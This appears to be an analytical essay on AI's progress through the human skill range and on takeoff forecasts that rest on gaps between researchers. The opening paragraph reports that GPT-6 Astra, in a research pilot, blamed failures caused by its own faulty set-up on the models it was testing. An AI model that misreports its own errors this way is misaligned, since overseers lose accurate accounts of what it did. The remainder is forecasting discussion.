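The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards for human employees. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22 per cent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, whereas a careful research assistant would have suspected the set-up.

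Hong reported the next round of tests in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar general scores can evidently be at quite different places in the human range on real work.

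The October test also excluded a simple chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually did the task acceptably on the first try and Epoch had started using the model for it. Removing tasks once AI can do them keeps a test useful, but it makes the results look worse, because AI will always be failing at most of the tasks that remain.

METR found a similar weakness in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41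 times Google's. These ratios may exaggerate the gap, because tasks inside a company are messier than METR's and each company measures success in its own way. Those differences are unlikely to explain all of it, though.

AI also still makes mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) collected 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When models had to be right on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question, the average fell to 86 per cent.

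Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do, not the level it can be relied on to reach. The drop from 97 to 86 per cent isn't necessarily a sign of deep incapacity, because a model that slipped at random 3 per cent of the time would get five answers in a row right 86 per cent of the time. But the errors were not spread evenly. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of them, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text.

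Measured crossing times also depend on whether AI is judged by its best performance (its ceiling) or its worst (its floor). A person who can multiply two-digit numbers rarely forgets how, so for people one test score usually covers both. But in 2026 an AI system could prove a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove and also misread a simple picture. AI crosses the human range early if judged by its best performance, but may not yet have entered it if judged by its worst.

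### A forecast from 2023

In 2023, an internet forum user tried to test the narrow-band view against the language models of the time. The user took GPT-2 (February 2019) to be roughly at a chimpanzee's level and GPT-4 (March 2023) to be above the village idiot's. If, as Yudkowsky's diagram shows, the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from the chimpanzee to the village idiot, an AI as able as Einstein should follow within about a year. The user thought this very unlikely and asked whether the diagram had failed.

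No such AI had appeared by the spring of 2024, when the best systems had yet to win a silver medal at the olympiad. If disproving Erdős's conjecture counts as work at Einstein's level, the wait was 38 months, about three-quarters of the 49 months between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the standard is a new theory like Einstein's, or all-round competence at a researcher's job, no AI has met it yet.

The result falls between two extremes. Yudkowsky's second diagram places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point, which would mean AI passes from one to the other in weeks or months. On Alexander's invented "Zoological IQ" scale, the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is five times the gap between a chimpanzee and the village idiot. At the pace of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, AI would take 20 years to cross it, until 2043. In mathematics, AI has already progressed faster than that.

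Yudkowsky accepted part of the criticism. In an interview that year, he said GPT-4 was staying near human level for longer than he had pictured. He explained that a machine with every ability had been easier to imagine than one with only some.

But the forecast tests the narrow human range together with two other assumptions: that AI progresses steadily, and that GPT-2 and GPT-4 have a place on the line from mouse to Einstein. People who replied to the question mostly disputed the last one. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, which no chimpanzee can do, but it couldn't find food or climb a tree. GPT-4 could answer more questions about law and chemistry than almost anyone, but it couldn't walk across a village. If neither model belongs on the line, its distance from Einstein is undefined, and the missed date mainly shows that this is a bad way to forecast AI.

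### Other reasons why crossing times vary

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on the width of that range and the speed of progress, which has changed enormously. Small groups wrote the chess programs of the 1960s for machines far weaker than a modern phone. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that rate held, it doubled about ten times while AI went from children's word problems to Erdős's conjecture. During the 49 years of the chess crossing, the computing that a given sum could buy doubled perhaps 25 times. The chess crossing therefore took almost eleven times as many years as the mathematical one, but only two and a half times as many doublings. The comparison is rough, because it mixes computing used to train models with computing used to play chess, and ignores better methods and larger research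 teams. Still, it suggests that faster growth in computing could account for much of the difference.

The source of the training data also affects the speed. A language model trained on human writing quickly reaches ordinary competence, but the writing offers little to learn from beyond that level. In mathematics and programming, developers got further by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Research plans and graphic designs are harder to check, and Epoch found models weakest on these tasks. Some of the slow progress in such work may therefore come from a lack of feedback rather than a large gap between ordinary and excellent performance.

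The choice of tasks also biases the record. Contests favour tasks with a wide human range, and people date only finished crossings. A crossing that started in 2021 can be in the record only if it took less than six years, so slower ones that started that year are still missing. Text summarisation is an example of the slow progress the record can miss. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, researchers first tried it in 1958, and AI reached beginner level in 2005 and an average human's level, unreliably, in 2019.

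A single score can also combine skills that AI acquires at very different times. Suppose a job needs five skills, and AI takes one year to cross the human range in each. It enters the range for the first skill in 2010 and for another skill every three years after that. Its average performance would be between weak and excellent from 2010 to 2023. An observer would report a crossing time of thirteen years and conclude that the human range was wide, although it was narrow for every skill.

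Chess was partly like this. Programs found short combinations of moves better than any human long before they could win matches, and many strong players in the 1990s expected poor long-term strategy to keep them from the world title. One person who replied to the 2023 question generalized from such cases that AI's results depend mostly on its strongest skills while it is far below human level, and on its weakest skills as it nears the top. On this view, progress will seem to slow as AI approaches the best humans, even if no single skill is improving more slowly.

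Recent models are still uneven across skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on versions of Epoch's index. That is a six-point difference, while only two points separated the model overall from its nearest rival, Fable 5.1. Mathematics and software engineering are closely related human skills, so the difference would presumably be larger between mathematics and, say, graphic design.

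### A narrow range or faster progress?

Crossing times have become much shorter on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Board games took three to five decades, while contest mathematics and programming took about four years. Counting only finished crossings favours fast ones, but this can't explain all of the difference, because mathematics and programming are among the most demanding things people do and weren't selected after the fact for their speed. There is no such trend for whole jobs yet, because AI hasn't completed a crossing on Epoch's tasks or on freelance work in general.

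A narrow human range would shorten the time AI takes to pass from weak to best human performance, but so would faster progress, whatever the width of the range. There is direct evidence that progress has sped up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, AI now takes two years to cross a range that would have taken it four, even though people differ as much as before.

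General acceleration should shorten both the time AI spends below the human range and the time it spends inside it, whereas a narrow range should make the time inside short compared with the time below, whatever the speed of progress. Chess programs played like beginners almost as soon as they could play, then took 49 years to reach the best human level. Draughts programs took about five years to reach beginner level and 38 more to pass the champion. In poker, the time below was at least 14 years and the time inside at least 18, even though the second period is counted from the level of an above-average player. None of these games fits Yudkowsky's diagram, in which the human range is narrow compared with the distance below it.

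Image recognition and contest programming seem to fit the pattern of a long approach to the human range and a short crossing. In image recognition, AI spent at least 14 years below the level of untrained humans, then took three years to go from there to the level of trained humans. OpenAI's general language models took about six years from the first GPT to reach the 11th percentile of competitors in contest programming, and seven more months to reach the 99.8th. But in both cases, the pace changed sharply at about the time AI entered the human range. Neural networks running on graphics chips transformed image recognition in 2012, and training on checkable answers transformed programming in 2024. A sudden improvement in method would have produced a short crossing even if the human range was wide.

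The record is therefore stronger evidence for faster progress than for a narrow human range. But the distinction can matter less in practice than the debate over the diagrams suggests. Programmers who compared themselves with GPT-4o in May 2024 had seven months before another OpenAI model outranked nearly all of them, whether the human range is narrow or wide.

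## How takeoff forecasts use differences between researchers

Forecasters care most about the human range of skill at AI research, because an AI that passes through it can speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how much better a leading company's best researchers are than its median ones, and uses that gap to define levels of ability no human has reached.

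### Milestones measured in human gaps

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does all the coding in AI research as well as the best human, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human at the whole job. It works 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for each human researcher it has.
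- A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best.
- Artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard at every cognitive task, with the gap taken between the median and the best professional in the whole field.

The gap between the median and the best researcher is a ratio, so two gaps multiply. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median, a superintelligent researcher, two gaps above the best, is nine times as good as the best.

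The size of the gap comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. For research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, it was 3.25 times.

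These answers affect the forecast speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that superhuman AI researchers would make software progress 25 times as fast as humans alone. Without the factor of 2.5 they include for raising everyone to the level of the best, the estimate would be about 10. Two more gaps in taste then each multiply the speed by 3.25, or roughly 10 together, which raises it from 25 to about 250.

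The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the two-gap definition but measures taste in SDs among human researchers. In one version, researchers in about the top 0.3 per cent have 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, they are 2.75 SDs above the median, and each SD multiplies taste by 1.6. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), AI in the model gains 3 SDs for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At that pace, AI would go from the median researcher's taste to that of the top 0.3 per cent in 11 months.

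### When two more gaps take twice as long

Suppose AI takes time *T* to go from the level of the median researcher to that of the best. If it keeps improving by the same factor in each period *T*, it will cross two more gaps of that size in another 2*T*.

Diminishing returns make each successive gap of the same size take longer to cross. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI improves by a fixed factor each time the total research effort so far doubles. In their central case, humans working without AI's help need ten years of research to build an AI equal to a median researcher and five more years (*T*) to build one equal to the best. Crossing each gap therefore multiplies the total effort by 1.5, from 10 years to 15, then to 22.5 and 33.75. The last two gaps take 18.75 years, or 3.75*T*. If *T* were ten years instead of five, each gap would double the total, and the last two would take 60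 years, or 6*T*.

With AI speeding up research to 25 times the human rate, 18.75 years of human research would take nine months, and at 250 times it would take four weeks. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, the speed rises as the research proceeds, so the median falls between the two, at about four months.

To combine the two effects, let *d* be the factor by which the effort needed for a gap grows from one gap to the next, and *g* the factor by which research speeds up over each gap. Each gap then takes *d*/*g* times as long as the one before. If *T* is the calendar time for the first gap, with AI's help included, the two gaps above the best human take

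*T* × (*d*/*g* + (*d*/*g*)²).

| Speed-up per gap (*g*) | Effort per gap constant (*d* = 1) | Effort grows by half (*d* = 1.5) | Effort doubles (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 2*T* | 3.75*T* | 6*T* |
| 1.5 | 1.1*T* | 2*T* | 3.1*T* |
| 3.25 | 0.4*T* | 0.7*T* | 1.0*T* |

The answer is exactly 2*T* if research speeds up as fast as it gets harder, less if it speeds up faster, and more if it speeds up more slowly.

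The later model makes the same comparison continuously. Research effort *R* is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Software efficiency *S*, which describes how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing, grows according to

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × *R*,

where *β* describes how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Suppose each doubling of effective compute, meaning computing adjusted for better software, brings *m* doublings of taste. If *m* is greater than *β*, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of software efficiency quicker than the last. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. One set of Lifland's parameters gave it a 38 per cent chance.

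### How the width of the range changes the forecast

A wider gap between the median and the best researcher can speed up or slow down the forecast takeoff, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. The table shows how long AI takes to go from the level of the best human to two such gaps above it. The third column uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's 18.75 years of human research and their starting speed of 25, and assumes the speed rises exponentially as the work proceeds. The last column assumes instead that AI's taste doubles every three months.

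| Best researcher's taste compared with the median's | Taste two gaps above the best, compared with the median's | Time if the research effort is fixed | Time if taste doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 6 months | 3.5 months |
| 3.25 times | 34 times | 3.5 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 months | 20 months |

A wide range makes takeoff faster in the third column, because AI gains more taste for the same work, and slower in the last column, because AI must improve more to cross it. The later model is closer to the third column because its AI gains human SDs at a fixed rate. If the best researchers in that model had twice the median's taste instead of 3.7 times, each SD would add less taste and *m* would fall by almost half, which could turn an accelerating takeoff into one that slows down.

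There seems to be little reason to expect AI to gain human standard deviations at a fixed rate. If researchers differed more, each standard deviation would be a larger improvement, but that improvement would be no easier for AI to make. Measuring AI's improvement directly, as in the last column, avoids this problem.

### How good the estimate of the gap is

Eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their forecast as relying substantially on intuitive judgement. They also cite conversations with researchers and the very high pay of top staff. That pay shows that companies value the best people highly, but part of that value comes from keeping them away from competitors.

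Leading AI companies also hire only people who are very good. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that this cut-off puts the weakest employee closer to the median than the best employee is, and say they ignored this for lack of time. The choice of sample matters even more to the definition of superintelligence. They guess that the median researcher at a leading company has 3 to 10 times the taste of the median AI researcher in the world. The best researcher would then have about 10 to 33 times the taste of the world's median researcher, compared with 3.25 times that of the company's median researcher. If superintelligence is defined as twice the gap above the best human, using the world's median would raise the requirement from 10 times the best human's taste to between 100 and 1,000 times.

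People also judge colleagues by results, which depend on more than skill. A researcher with a reputation for good judgement tends to get more computing, stronger collaborators and first choice of projects. The survey asked about everyone at a company improving together, which should remove some of this bias, but respondents could only draw on what they had seen. If output is several factors multiplied together, as Shockley proposed, modest advantages in each could look like one large advantage in taste. On the other hand, the later model could underestimate the effect of taste because it averages taste over all researchers. A few of the best may set the direction for everyone else and so contribute far more than their share.

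The largest leap is from humans to machines. In the later model, a superintelligent researcher is 8.25 SDs above the median. On a bell curve, about one in 10¹⁶ researchers at leading AI companies would be that good, and 10¹⁶ is more than a million times the world's population. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that ability probably doesn't stop at the best person so far, and speculate that the best possible human might be as far above today's top researchers as those are above their ordinary peers. They expect that machines could go far beyond that, with at least a thousandfold advantage over the best humans in choosing experiments.

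That seems a fair argument that there is room above the best humans, but, as with Grace's rocket cars, we can't infer from it how much work each gap takes. Forecasters can safely use the human gap to say where a milestone lies, but if they use the time AI takes to cross one gap to predict the next two, they have to assume that the difficulty of AI research follows the spread of human talent. Only the assumption about diminishing returns connects the two.

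### Measuring taste with TasteVal

In October 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave forecasters their first direct measurement of part of this skill. It tested 20 AI models on eight research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a type of AI chip.

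Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding AI with the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The score is a ratio of computing time, so if the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a result that a model reached in 20, the model has twice the expert's taste.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency among leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human attempt, most of which was salary.

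TasteVal compares machines with people but doesn't measure how much researchers differ from one another. Its baseline is the best of about three people, not the best researcher at a company. If each SD multiplies taste by 1.6, the best of three would typically have 1.5 times the median expert's taste. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.4 times the median expert's taste, close to the 3.7 that the AI Futures Project's model uses for top researchers. This comparison is rough, because the confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 6.5 and the recruited experts may differ from the staff of a leading company. At 1.6 times per SD, doubling every three months is almost 6 SDs a year.

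The result is less dramatic when measured by the quality of the final answer. Scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. The two measures can differ because extra experiments improve the answer less and less towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better final answer can correspond to a large saving in computing. Forecasting models need the efficiency figure because they treat taste as a multiplier on computing. But a system that reaches an expert's answer much sooner may still have trouble producing a much better one.

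Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human attempts started by measuring how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any human submission, so these tasks may not call for invention. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Real research rarely comes with a clean score, and it also involves deciding which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test.

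Another test suggests that models are weaker at that part of the job. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared them with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the human work but did much worse at matching its concrete approaches. This doesn't show whose ideas would have worked better, because proposals were judged against what people chose to work on, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

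Takeoff would come sooner if AI's taste kept improving at the rate recently measured by TasteVal. Kokotajlo's August 2026 parameters for the AI Futures Project's model had taste doubling with every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that figure with the 4.6 points implied by TasteVal. The model's chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that the unmeasured parts of taste improve just as quickly and that tasks on a single chip are a guide to research on many thousands.

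### A model without the human range

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought model a software intelligence explosion without using differences between people. Davidson and Houlden look mainly at how much less computing power newer software needs for the same performance. The central quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

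Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. If effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and with *r* at 0.8 it takes 19 per cent more. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take about 25 years at *r* = 0.8, six years at *r* = 1.2 and two and a half years at *r* = 4. In practice *r* should fall as software approaches its limits, and shortages of computing for experiments would slow progress further.

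Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies an *r* of about 4, whereas Davidson estimated 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. Part of the disagreement comes from the range of ability among human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that going from the median to the best researcher is a fivefold gain and takes 50 per cent more total effort. If the gain were only twofold, the same calculation would give an *r* of 1.7.

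They reply that efficiency trends miss an important kind of gain, because new software can do things that old software couldn't do with any amount of computing, just as Magnus Carlsen wouldn't match the best chess programs after a billion years of study. Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for such gains, but they think this is too little. The objection is reasonable, but their alternative replaces a quantity measured over years of AI progress with one that eight people guessed. Davidson's approach still needs a comparison with human researchers to determine when AI can replace them, but above that level it compares software with other software.

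### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved back and forth. *AI 2027* described superhuman coders in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The December 2025 model moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75 per cent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) changed the forecast only slightly.

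METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed had the largest effect on the forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

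None of this shift came from new evidence about how much researchers differ, but two of the group's six methods do use the gap between human researchers. One extends the recent trend in AI's research taste linearly and reaches the best human researcher in July or September 2027. The other keeps only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate, and gives a median of February 2027. In the median run, AI has the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 and needs another 11 months at the 2025 pace of progress to match the best. Doubling that pace cuts the time to five and a half months, which roughly reproduces the February date.

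By the same arithmetic, the date depends most on how many SDs AI gains each year. If it gained 0.5 instead of 3, the date would move to the middle of 2029. If the best researchers were 50% further above the median, measured in SDs, the date would move by less than three months, to May 2027. In ronbodkin's version of the model, the only part of taste that improves as slowly as 0.5 SDs a year is the ability to tell whether a better score means a better system in real use. That alone delays AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

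The other four methods don't use the gap between human researchers. Three extrapolate from how much AI speeds up staff, what share of Anthropic's research tasks it automates, and how much research speeds up with each point on Epoch's index. The fourth uses a simple model of Davidson's. They forecast a superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own work. But the group would still forecast a superhuman researcher in 2027 or 2028 without the answers eight friends gave about their colleagues. Those answers matter more to the forecast of what happens afterwards. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but its evidence covers AI working alongside human researchers,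 not AI that has surpassed them.
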